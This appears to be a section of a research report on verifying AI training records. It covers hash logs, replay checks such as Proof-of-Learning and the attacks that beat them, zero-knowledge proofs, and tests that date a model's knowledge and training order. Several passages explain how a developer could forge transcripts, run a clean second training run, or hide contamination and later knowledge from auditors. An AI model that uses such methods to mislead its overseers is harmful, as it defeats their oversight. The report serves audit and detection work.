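Developers have good reasons to resist handing over their records. A holder with the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for spies. Training logs reveal methods that a competitor would pay for, and a court could order the holder to produce them in an unrelated lawsuit. Employees who expect disclosure may stop writing candid notes. These objections are strong when one company holds full checkpoints, but weak when only hashes are deposited. For encrypted logs, splitting the key among several parties addresses most of the security concern, but a court could still order disclosure unless legislators protect such deposits.

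Holders can also fail. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, went bankrupt in 2011, weeks after the public learned that hackers had forged certificates in its name. Keeping copies with several holders guards against this, as does a clause that names a successor. Similarly, if a thief steals a SCITT service's signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft, and newer entries then need new receipts. The standard lets an issuer register the same statement with several services, which is worth the extra effort for a commitment that must last for years.

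The delay between an event and its entry in the log gives the developer time to rewrite the record. If the hypothetical developer had registered all its training records together on 21 May, it would have had weeks to remove an awkward restart or replace a dataset. Automatic hourly entries would reduce that time to an hour. They would also make gaps easy to spot, so a reviewer could ask about a weekend in April with no entries. But a developer could complete a training run privately in winter, edit the records, and then enter them in the log hour by hour in spring as if the run were live.

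A log also preserves false entries as securely as true ones. Under the SCITT standard, registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Xu and colleagues built a prototype that keeps a hash-chained training ledger, and they say it establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the training was correct. A developer can register a made-up training log on time, in order and with valid receipts. That log is then a signed, permanent statement that a whistleblower's copy or a later investigation could contradict, as happened with WoSign's false dates. Without such evidence, a reviewer who wants to find the lie has to test whether the recorded steps could have produced the recorded checkpoints.

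## Checking that recorded checkpoints follow from one another

Training gives a model's checkpoints an order of their own, because each update starts from the weights that the previous update left behind. In its simplest form, training step *t* computes

*Wₜ₊₁* = *Wₜ* − *η* · *g*(*Wₜ*, *Bₜ*)

where *Wₜ* stands for the weights before the step and *Bₜ* for the batch of text. The gradient *g* gives the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest, and the learning rate *η* sets how far the weights move the other way. A complete starting point also includes the optimizer state. Nobody knows how to find the weights after step 1,000 without computing the steps before it.

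A reviewer who has the weights, optimizer state, batches and settings can replay part of a run. Suppose a developer's training transcript covers 500,000 steps and contains a checkpoint for every 2,500. The reviewer picks one of the 200 segments, loads the checkpoint at its start, reruns the 2,500 steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the second checkpoint follows from the first under the stated data and settings, which hash commitments alone cannot establish.

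### Rerunning the recorded steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) described this method, which they called Proof-of-Learning, in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*. They wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a model. Only the real trainer has the intermediate versions of the weights, even if a thief has the finished ones. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batch order and settings, and a verifier later reruns some of the steps between saves.

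The verifier cannot demand identical weights, because two graphics processors (GPUs) doing the same calculation can give slightly different results. In Jia and colleagues' method, the verifier accepts a step if the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights is below a threshold. They set the threshold at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data. To save time, the verifier checks only the one or two largest updates in each epoch, or pass through the data. Jia and colleagues found that honest updates tend to be small, whereas the forgeries they tried contained a large jump somewhere.

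### How forgers got past the check

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven inventors of the method, showed how to exploit both shortcuts in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. With almost no computation, a forger who has only the finished model can invent checkpoints so close together that every error stays below a fixed threshold. A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the largest updates can compute those honestly and invent the rest.

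Later methods fixed both problems. They measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, so tiny steps no longer pass automatically, and they choose at least some of the segments at random. But Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove such a check secure. No one has an exact model of the noise that hardware adds, and it is an open question whether someone who knows the final weights can construct a valid path to them with less computation than training takes.

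Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to steer a new training run towards the weights of an existing model. They trained two small image classifiers on the same data from different random starts. The two sets of weights ended up about 71 units apart, although each was only about 55 units from zero. When the researchers tried to steer a new run towards an existing model's weights, no single training example moved it closer. They recommended that trainers commit to their data in advance and timestamp the record.

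### Deriving the data order from the data

Jia and colleagues were defending against thieves who want to use less computing power than the original trainer. A claim about the order of steps is harder to check because the developer itself might cheat, and it has plenty of computing power and a genuine transcript to work from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this case with a method called Proof-of-Training-Data. The method is meant to catch a developer that presents a false dataset, even if the developer can use more computing power on the forgery than it used on training.

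A developer with a free hand could choose starting weights close to the model it wants, or arrange the batches so that they push the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing a random seed from the data itself:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₙ*) ‖ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the documents, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Swapping a single document changes the seed, and therefore the order of all the data. The developer therefore has no practical way to find a second dataset that explains the same checkpoints. In the invented timeline, the developer could compute the seed from the Merkle root it published on 2 March, which would tie the run to the dated archive.

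The number *r* lets developers run several experiments on the same data. It also gives them about four billion possible runs to choose from, and the transcript of one run does not reveal the others.

Replaying every segment would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to all of them. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

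*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss on held-out texts is 3.20 and the loss on *d* is 3.12, *M* is 0.08. In an honest transcript, *M* should on average be highest at the first checkpoint after the segment that contains *d*.

Choi and colleagues found this pattern when they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also found it in the Pythia models, whose makers publish the exact data order. It was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. A verifier who tests 1% of the texts needs about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, not counting any replay.

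They then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| Forgery | How a verifier can detect it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints show no peak for their own data |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many declared texts look like text the model has never seen |
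| Adding undeclared data | Replaying the affected segment gives different weights |

The last forgery matters most for the claim about frozen data. The memory test does not reveal it, because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared texts. A large addition in a single segment makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows which segment to replay, but the developer can mask this by skipping some declared data in the same segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition within a few segments would escape detection. A reviewer who suspects that the undeclared data included a particular benchmark could do better by computing *M* for its questions at every checkpoint and looking for a sudden rise.

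Proof-of-Training-Data also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training, so the developer cannot fix it in advance. The memory effect seems weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round every result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs split large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. Over many training steps, the rounding differences grow until two runs of the same training end with clearly different weights, even if both were done honestly.

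Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made replay exact across three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Occasionally a result falls so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs which way to round results near a boundary, and the auditor uses the log during replay.

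With this rounding log, the trainer and auditor got identical weights for an image network with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. They could then compare hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them, so a forger could not exploit an error tolerance. If the final hashes differ, the two parties search a Merkle tree of checkpoints for the first one on which they disagree, and a judge needs to examine only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

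With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about twenty of its entries. Each step covered 512 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. At that rate, the log for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which covered 8.8 billion tokens, would fill roughly 340 terabytes.

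In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept the noise and try to measure it better. Their system is designed for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model. Members of a committee rerun an interval of the training and compute the gradient twice on the same batch, once at their own endpoint and once at the provider's. They sort the differences between the two gradients by size and compare each percentile with a limit, which is the largest difference seen at that percentile in honest runs on ten types of GPU, multiplied by three for safety. A deviation in a small group of weights shows up in the top percentiles, whereas a single overall distance could average it away.

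Su and colleagues tested this with a provider that nudges each update towards a chosen wrong answer, as strongly as the check allows. On Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, every such attack succeeded against a check based on weight distance when the intervals were 2,000 steps long, while none succeeded against the gradient check. With or without their version of the memory test, 86% of the attacks worked. The gradient check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work under fixed conditions, and up to 1.1% when they reused limits calibrated on another dataset. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, and it requires a majority of the committee to be honest.

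### How many segments to check

If a developer has forged a fraction *f* of the segments and a reviewer replays *m* segments at random, each check misses the forgery with probability 1 − *f*. The chance of catching at least one forged segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

| Share of segments forged | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
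| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |

The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work as well on ten million segments as on ten thousand. For short runs, the true chance of catching a forgery is slightly higher because the reviewer never draws the same segment twice. The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a forged segment and that the developer could not predict which segments the reviewer would draw.

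In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure to meet the second condition. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps, puts the checkpoints of each epoch into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random value generated after publication, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments to check. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

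They tested the formula on three types of small neural network with at most 500,000 parameters. With ten checks, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs will pass if the trainer has fabricated a tenth of the segments, and at most 3% if the trainer has fabricated three tenths. In the tests, 31 to 49% and 2 to 4% passed, respectively. One forged run passed even though the verifier had checked a segment with fabricated steps. The trainer had honestly computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the verifier had to set a loose tolerance for that network because of GPU noise.

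Nguyen and colleagues also found a flaw in drawing a fixed number of segments one epoch at a time. After the last draw, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without being caught. They suggest checking each segment with a fixed probability instead, so that the trainer cannot predict future draws from past ones. In their experiments they fixed the draws at the start of each run, and they have not yet built the public ledger.

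Random checks work against large forgeries but can easily miss contamination, which takes very little data. A benchmark of 200 questions at 100 tokens each has 20,000 tokens. One step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run covered 491,520 tokens, so the benchmark would fill about 4% of a single step. If the hypothetical developer added it to 100 of its 500,000 steps, a reviewer who replayed 300 random steps would have a 94% chance of missing all 100.

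OVIG requires providers to put down a deposit to make up for the low chance of detecting cheating. In Su and colleagues' main example, a committee of five replays 25 of 500 intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computation. A provider that alters one interval has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing its deposit. Su and colleagues estimate that a deposit of about $493 would make cheating unprofitable for a provider that mainly wants to save on GPU rental. An AI company whose reputation depends on a benchmark score or a safety finding has far more to gain from cheating, so it would have to put down a much larger deposit.

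### Replaying steps as they happen

To check single steps after the run, the developer would have to save the complete state before every step. For a trillion-parameter model at 14 terabytes each, 500,000 such states would fill 7 million terabytes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid this by checking steps while the run is still in progress. A recording program runs on the developer's machine, next to the training code, and does the following:

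1. Before each update, it records a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records a new sketch and a new hash.
3. It computes a random-looking number from these records and from secret keys, and this number selects about 1% of steps for a check.
4. For a selected step, it restores the earlier state, reruns the update and compares the results.
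5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once and links it to the previous record.

Whether a step is checked depends on its result, so the developer cannot cheat only on steps it knows will go unchecked. Each record must also start from the weights and optimizer state that the previous record ended with, so the signed records form a continuous chain.

A sketch is much quicker to compute than a full hash. To compute it, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random directions and hashes the result. An edit to a row can leave the sketch unchanged only if it alters more weights in that row than there are directions.

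The chain also contains a short fingerprint of every run of tokens above a chosen length. Anyone can use these fingerprints to check whether a passage occurred in the training batches. This check is more useful than proving that a passage is absent from a committed dataset, because it covers the text the developer actually fed to the model. However, it still misses paraphrases.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. By checking 1% of steps, they caught nearly all swaps, additions and removals of data that were spread evenly over the run and large enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research. If only a few steps were altered, the check would usually miss them, as the detection formula predicts. The tests used two GPUs, so it is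 unclear how much the method would slow down training on a cluster of thousands.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. A developer could in principle design an edit that leaves the sketch unchanged. A replay would then catch the edit only if it changed the one weight that the program compares exactly. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such edits for a 100-million-parameter model, and the sketch exposed every one they report.

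A more serious weakness is that the recording program has to keep its keys secret from the owner of the machine it runs on. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, rewriting it so that people cannot easily understand or alter it. They make the strong assumption that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. Cryptanalysts broke the first published cipher protected this way about two years after it appeared, and a leading AI company could assign very capable engineers and models to breaking the program. If it succeeded, the company could sign any chain it liked. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that replaces the obfuscation with a cryptographic proof, and attested hardware could serve the same purpose.

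### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. For training, the developer would publish commitments to its dataset, its starting weights and its final weights. The proof would then show that the stated training program turns the committed data and starting weights into the committed final weights. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the data or the model, and without having to trust a reviewer.

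Such a proof covers every step, so a developer could not secretly add a benchmark to any of them. On the invented timeline, a reader would check the proof against the dataset root of 2 March. The documents would remain secret, but the reader would know they were older than the benchmark.

The obstacle is that the developer has to translate the whole calculation into equations that a proof system can handle, which takes far more work than the training itself. Srivastava and colleagues collected some published figures. One system took 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof for a single pass of logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, over 262,144 items. Another took 22 minutes for one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters on a batch of 16 images. The rounding-log method took 6 seconds for the same task, but it requires an auditor who sees everything.

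Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes less than a second per update, also for 10 million parameters. The two figures are hard to compare because they are for different systems and probably different networks. Neither paper quotes a measured time for a larger model. Even at one second per update, a trillion-parameter model would need about 28 hours per step if the time grew in proportion to model size, and its batches would also be much larger.

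Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. It is therefore an argument that a suitable system could exist, not a system that developers can use now.

### A clean second run

These methods show how the checkpoints in a record follow from one another, but none of them alone shows when the training took place or that the recorded run was the only one.

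Suppose the developer adds web pages with benchmark answers to its training data in mid-April and releases the resulting model on 1 July. In August, a regulator asks for the training transcript. The developer goes back to its clean data archive from 2 March, trains a second model on it and hands over the transcript of that run. Every segment passes a replay, each checkpoint shows the expected memorization of its training data, and even a zero-knowledge proof would be valid, because the second run happened as described. The developer could also branch off from the last clean checkpoint in April and redo only the training after it.

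Repeating most of a frontier training run would be expensive, but repeating a short fine-tuning stage is cheap. If the contamination happened during fine-tuning, the cost would hardly deter the developer from repeating that stage.

Dated commitments make this much harder. If the developer enters each checkpoint's hash in a public log on the day it saves the checkpoint, a transcript handed over in August has to match hashes from March, April and May. To have a clean transcript ready, the developer would have had to train both versions side by side from mid-April and log only the clean one. That takes planning and twice the computing power for those weeks. A reviewer can also use the dates to check whether the stated hardware could have completed the steps between two checkpoints in the time available.

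The 2026 systems differ in how much they help to date training steps. In OVIG, the provider posts its commitments only after training, so they show that the run had ended by then but not when it began. Under SciCheck, the trainer publishes a root after each epoch. That suits small networks, but language-model developers often go through most of their data only about once, so they would need to publish a root every few thousand steps. Liu and Sharma's software streams its records to a public website during training. If the website logged when the records arrived, almost every step would have its own latest possible date.

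The developer can also set an earliest possible date for the run by using a value from a randomness beacon as the number *r* in Choi and colleagues' seed. The starting weights and the data order then depend on a value that nobody knew before the beacon published it, so no checkpoint in that run can be older than the value. If the developer names in advance which beacon value it will use, it also can't choose among four billion seeds. The developer could still have trained a different model on the same data in private.

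Which dates readers need depends on the claim. To check the claim about frozen data, they need a date for the archive and an unbroken chain from the archive to the released model. They don't need the date of training, because the archive's date already shows that the data could not have included the benchmark. To check the claim that the developer chose its checkpoint before the tests of 5 June, readers also need a date by which the checkpoint existed, since the chain proves little without one.

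### From the last checkpoint to the release

The clean second run also fails if outsiders know which weights the developer released. It ends at different weights from the first run, so its transcript doesn't lead to the model that users got on 1 July. Reviewers can notice this only if the protocol has them compare the end of the chain with the released model.

Nguyen and colleagues admit that SciCheck does not yet check that the end of each segment matches the start of the next, or that the end of the last segment matches the submitted model. A trainer could therefore commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues note that both checks would need only the committed hashes. Su and colleagues check the end of the chain against the model the customer receives. With Liu and Sharma's system, anyone with the released weights can recompute the sketch and the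 full hash and look for them in the signed chain.

The transcript also has to go back to random starting weights, or to an earlier model with its own transcript. A fine-tuned model inherits whatever the original model learned, including any benchmark answers, and Liu and Sharma make no claim about what is hidden in the starting weights.

Post-training needs its own checks. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many of the texts it then learns from. A reviewer who reruns only the weight updates cannot tell whether the model wrote those texts or the developer inserted benchmark answers among them, so the reviewer must also rerun some of the text generation. The developer also needs to record each conversion of the weights before release in enough detail for a reviewer to repeat it.

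If users can reach a model only through an API, an inspector has to compare the last checkpoint in the chain with the weights on the company's servers. The inspector also needs the training transcript, which the developer may withhold. If the developer does, outsiders can only run statistical tests on the finished model, which may still contain traces of the order of its training data.

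## Traces of training order in the finished model

Even if a developer keeps its training transcript secret, anyone who can use the model can ask it about recent events and estimate from its answers when the training data ends. Researchers with more access can look in the weights for fainter traces of the order of the training steps. These methods need little or no cooperation from the developer, but their evidence is statistical and much less precise than a timestamp.

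### Where a model's knowledge ends

Nobody can know the date of an actor's sudden death in advance, so a model that reliably gives such dates must have learned them from text written afterwards. A tester can ask many such questions, sort them by date and look for the point where the answers get worse.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests a model with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from news articles, and the researchers kept those whose answers they judged unpredictable. The model being tested gets every question, with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it has no answer. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the correct one. An algorithm then divides the series of grades into periods with different averages, adding a break only where it improves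 the fit by more than a set penalty.

For xAI's model Grok-4, the average grade was 1.67 for events up to 18 November 2024. It fell there and again on 1 January 2025, after which the model declined 77% of the questions. xAI had stated a cutoff of November 2024, so the test supports the company's date. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for its own cutoff, it gave a date in late 2023. For other models the dates agree less well:

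| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Model's own answer | Breaks in the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the data for Claude Sonnet 4's initial pretraining may end in early 2023, and that Anthropic added a smaller amount of newer text later. But at least 13 of the models they tested, from nine companies, have a break in February 2023. A more likely explanation is that the questions became harder at that point, or that the companies used similar collections of web text. Testers should therefore compare each model with others and be wary of breaks they all share.

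### Two tests of the same model

The choice of questions can move the measured boundary by years. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that financial researchers use for backtesting. Backtesting means "predicting" past prices to see how well a method would have worked, so it is only meaningful if the model has not already learned the outcomes. The paper's test has 2,226 multiple-choice questions about US inflation, interest rates, exchange rates, stock prices and central bank decisions from 1999 to 2026.

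The researchers left out almost half of the numerical questions because a model could answer them by repeating last month's value. They also scored central bank decisions so that always answering "unchanged" gives no advantage. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing scores about 27%. The researchers place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. For a model that scored 67% on 2015–2020, the threshold would be 47%.

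By this measure, Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ends in the second quarter of 2021, after which its accuracy falls to chance. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023, ten quarters later. Pęzik and colleagues found the last break for the same model in September 2023. The two results are compatible because each test measures where knowledge of one type of fact ends. Hundreds of websites repeat a major news story, while few mention the average exchange rate for a particular month.

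Testing a model measures its knowledge more reliably than asking it what it knows. GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It picked the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it chose Intel's exact closing price for January 2021, $55.51, but labelled it a guess. Its measured knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024.

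### Stated cutoffs and the release date

A developer can honestly state a cutoff that is later than the end of its model's useful knowledge. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so a dataset frozen on 1 March contains little about February. The developer may give the date of the newest document in the dataset, while a test finds the point where coverage becomes thin.

The stated training cutoff can also be too early. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only pretraining, and post-training data, such as users' ratings of answers, can add newer facts months later. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about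 later events. When the researchers wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November 2023. They concede that it might have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

The release date is the only strict upper limit on how recent a model's training text can be, since its weights were final by then. For a downloadable model, outsiders can use a hash of the files to confirm that the weights have not changed since. For a model behind an API, they have to trust the company not to replace the weights under the same name. The company can also add facts through the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's chat app mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Testers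 also have to make sure the model cannot search the web.

The hypothetical developer released its model on 1 July, so the training data cannot be newer than that. This does not help check the claim about frozen data, because the benchmark had already been public for three months by then.

### The year implied by grammar

A test can also estimate the cutoff without asking about any event. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compared the probabilities of possible next words. If "was" or "were" is more likely than "is", "are" or "will", the model treats 2019 as past. The estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely.

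The method was tested on 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. Its estimates missed the true cutoff by ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for an older method based on how well a model predicts dated text. The estimates are also hard to manipulate. When a system prompt stated a different current year, the models repeated that year for 95% of the 351 years tried, but their grammar shifted to match it in only 1.7% of cases. Fine-tuning on text with altered years moved the grammar to the intended year in one of eight models.

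With an average error of ten months, the method cannot distinguish 1 March from 1 April. It could expose a developer that claims a cutoff several years too early, if the tester can see the model's next-word probabilities.

### Order within a training run

Training on the same texts in a different order gives different weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Text A moves it halfway towards 1, and text B moves it halfway towards −1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while the reverse order takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The later text has the stronger effect. If each text moves the weight only 1% of the way, the two results are −0.0001 and 0.0001, so small steps leave only a very faint trace of the order.

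*Commutator Memory* (2026) describes the same effect in language models trained on two data sources in sequence. Swapping the order of the sources, with the content and amount of training fixed, reverses the sign of the part of the weights that depends on order.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model derives from another model's training run. The tester needs a sample of texts from the run and the position of each in the training order. They measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each text, then compute the rank correlation *ρ* between probability and position. If the suspect model comes from that run, it should on average assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in training.

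The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the run. If the trainer shuffled the data at random and the null hypothesis is true, the positions are random numbers that have nothing to do with the suspect model. Any correlation is then a coincidence, whatever the texts contain. The p-value is the probability of a coincidence at least as strong as the observed correlation. For *n* texts and a small *ρ*, it depends on

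*t* ≈ *ρ*√*n*

A *t* of 5.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts gives a *t* of 1, which often happens by chance, but a million texts give a *t* of 10. The researchers cut the number of queries about tenfold by also measuring each text's probability under an unrelated model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

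The researchers tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and from OLMo, another open model family with published training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test took about 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. It also works if the API returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers. If the tester can't query the suspect model and has only text it wrote earlier, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the tester retrains the last part of the original run several times with the data reshuffled, but this is expensive for a large model.

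Kuditipudi and colleagues also used the test to find an error in published documentation. The makers of pythia-2.8b-deduped say they trained it on a dataset without duplicates, but it was almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

A reviewer could use the same approach to detect a clean second run. If the hypothetical developer trains again in August with a new shuffle and hands over that transcript, the order in the transcript should show no correlation with the model released on 1 July. But if the developer keeps the original shuffle and deletes only the offending pages, almost all the texts stay in the same relative order and the correlation remains. Deriving the order from the data, as Choi and colleagues do, prevents the developer from keeping the original shuffle after deleting pages.

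The developer does not have to reveal all its data for this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test is much less useful for finding when a small benchmark entered the data. With 200 questions and a correlation of 0.1, *t* is only 1.4, which chance alone would reach about once in twelve tries. The memorization test in Proof-of-Training-Data is better suited to that, but it needs the intermediate checkpoints.

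### Recency in a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for traces of training order in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in six stages. Each stage taught it facts about a different group of historical people. The researchers replaced the names with random strings so that nothing from pretraining could reveal which group a person belonged to.

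The researchers then asked the model about people from all six groups and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages lay almost on a straight line along one direction in the space of activations, in the order of training. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, could tell people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even though the researchers had not used those people to build it. Adjacent stages were harder to tell apart.

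The trace faded with further training but did not disappear. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, accuracy for the first and last groups had fallen to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for when the model had seen a particular question, rather than a particular person, reached only about 60% before the mixed training, which then erased that signal.

The most natural use of this method is to check claims about the order of post-training stages, such as whether safety training came before or after training on a certain dataset. To find the right direction, a reviewer would first need examples whose stage is known. Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked only with models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not test the order of pretraining data. A stage's position on the line also depends on the amount of training. When they trained one stage for 15 passes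 instead of 5, it moved further towards the recent end.

### Scores before and after publication

Many researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later questions, it may have been trained on the earlier ones. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems with known publication dates, has shown such drops.

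The drop can be absent even when the source material was public before the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 difficult questions from mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months. Eight models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, and on average they did about two percentage points better. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of some of the same papers, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff.

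Rewording seems to be responsible. When o4-mini rewrote the LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. Zhang and colleagues also used 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data and estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 78% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 18% of rewritten questions.

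A flat score therefore does not rule out contamination, as Zhang and colleagues stress. A drop does not prove it either, because the later questions may be harder. Later questions can also be easier. The rise in scores after the cutoff is unexplained, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that recent papers include more trivial results.

All the questions in the invented benchmark appeared on 1 April, so a tester would need a second set, written after the release on 1 July. If experts found the two sets equally hard and the model scored 80% on the old one and 60% on the new one, contamination would be the most likely explanation. The comparison could not show whether the questions entered the training data in April or in June.

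### Hiding and faking the traces

The simplest way to hide later knowledge is to tell the model not to use it. Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict stock prices a year after a given date. With no further instruction, 87% of GPT-4o's answers were suspiciously close to the true price. Explicitly telling it not to use later information reduced this to 7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell only from 87% to 44%. The question format may explain some of the difference between the two studies, since a multiple-choice question limits the model to a few values, while an open question lets it give any number.

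Training the model to decline questions about later events would hide extra data more thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last break, which could be due to not knowing the answers, being trained to refuse, or both. The grammar test would be harder to defeat, but it is too coarse to reveal a few extra months of data.

A developer that wants only a better benchmark score can avoid leaving any dated trace, because material such as algebra problems contains no news. If the invented developer added only the benchmark's questions and answers in mid-April, the model would learn nothing about events in April, and a test based on news would give the same cutoff as before. If the developer also reworded the questions, a search for signs that the model had memorized their exact wording would probably fail too.

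A developer can easily fake the correlation with training order if it can choose the order after training. It would measure the probability that the released model assigns to each document in a clean archive, sort the documents so that the most probable come last, and present the result as the training order. The p-value would be tiny but meaningless, because the order would not be independent of the model. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the order, or to the seed that produces it, before training starts.

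Erasing a genuine correlation with training order is harder. In the three cases where Kuditipudi and colleagues' evidence was weakest, fine-tuning had also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The recency signal in the activations is easier to manipulate. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model again on an early group of training data, that group moved to the most recent position. A developer could use this to make data from early in training look recent.

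### Later knowledge and its absence

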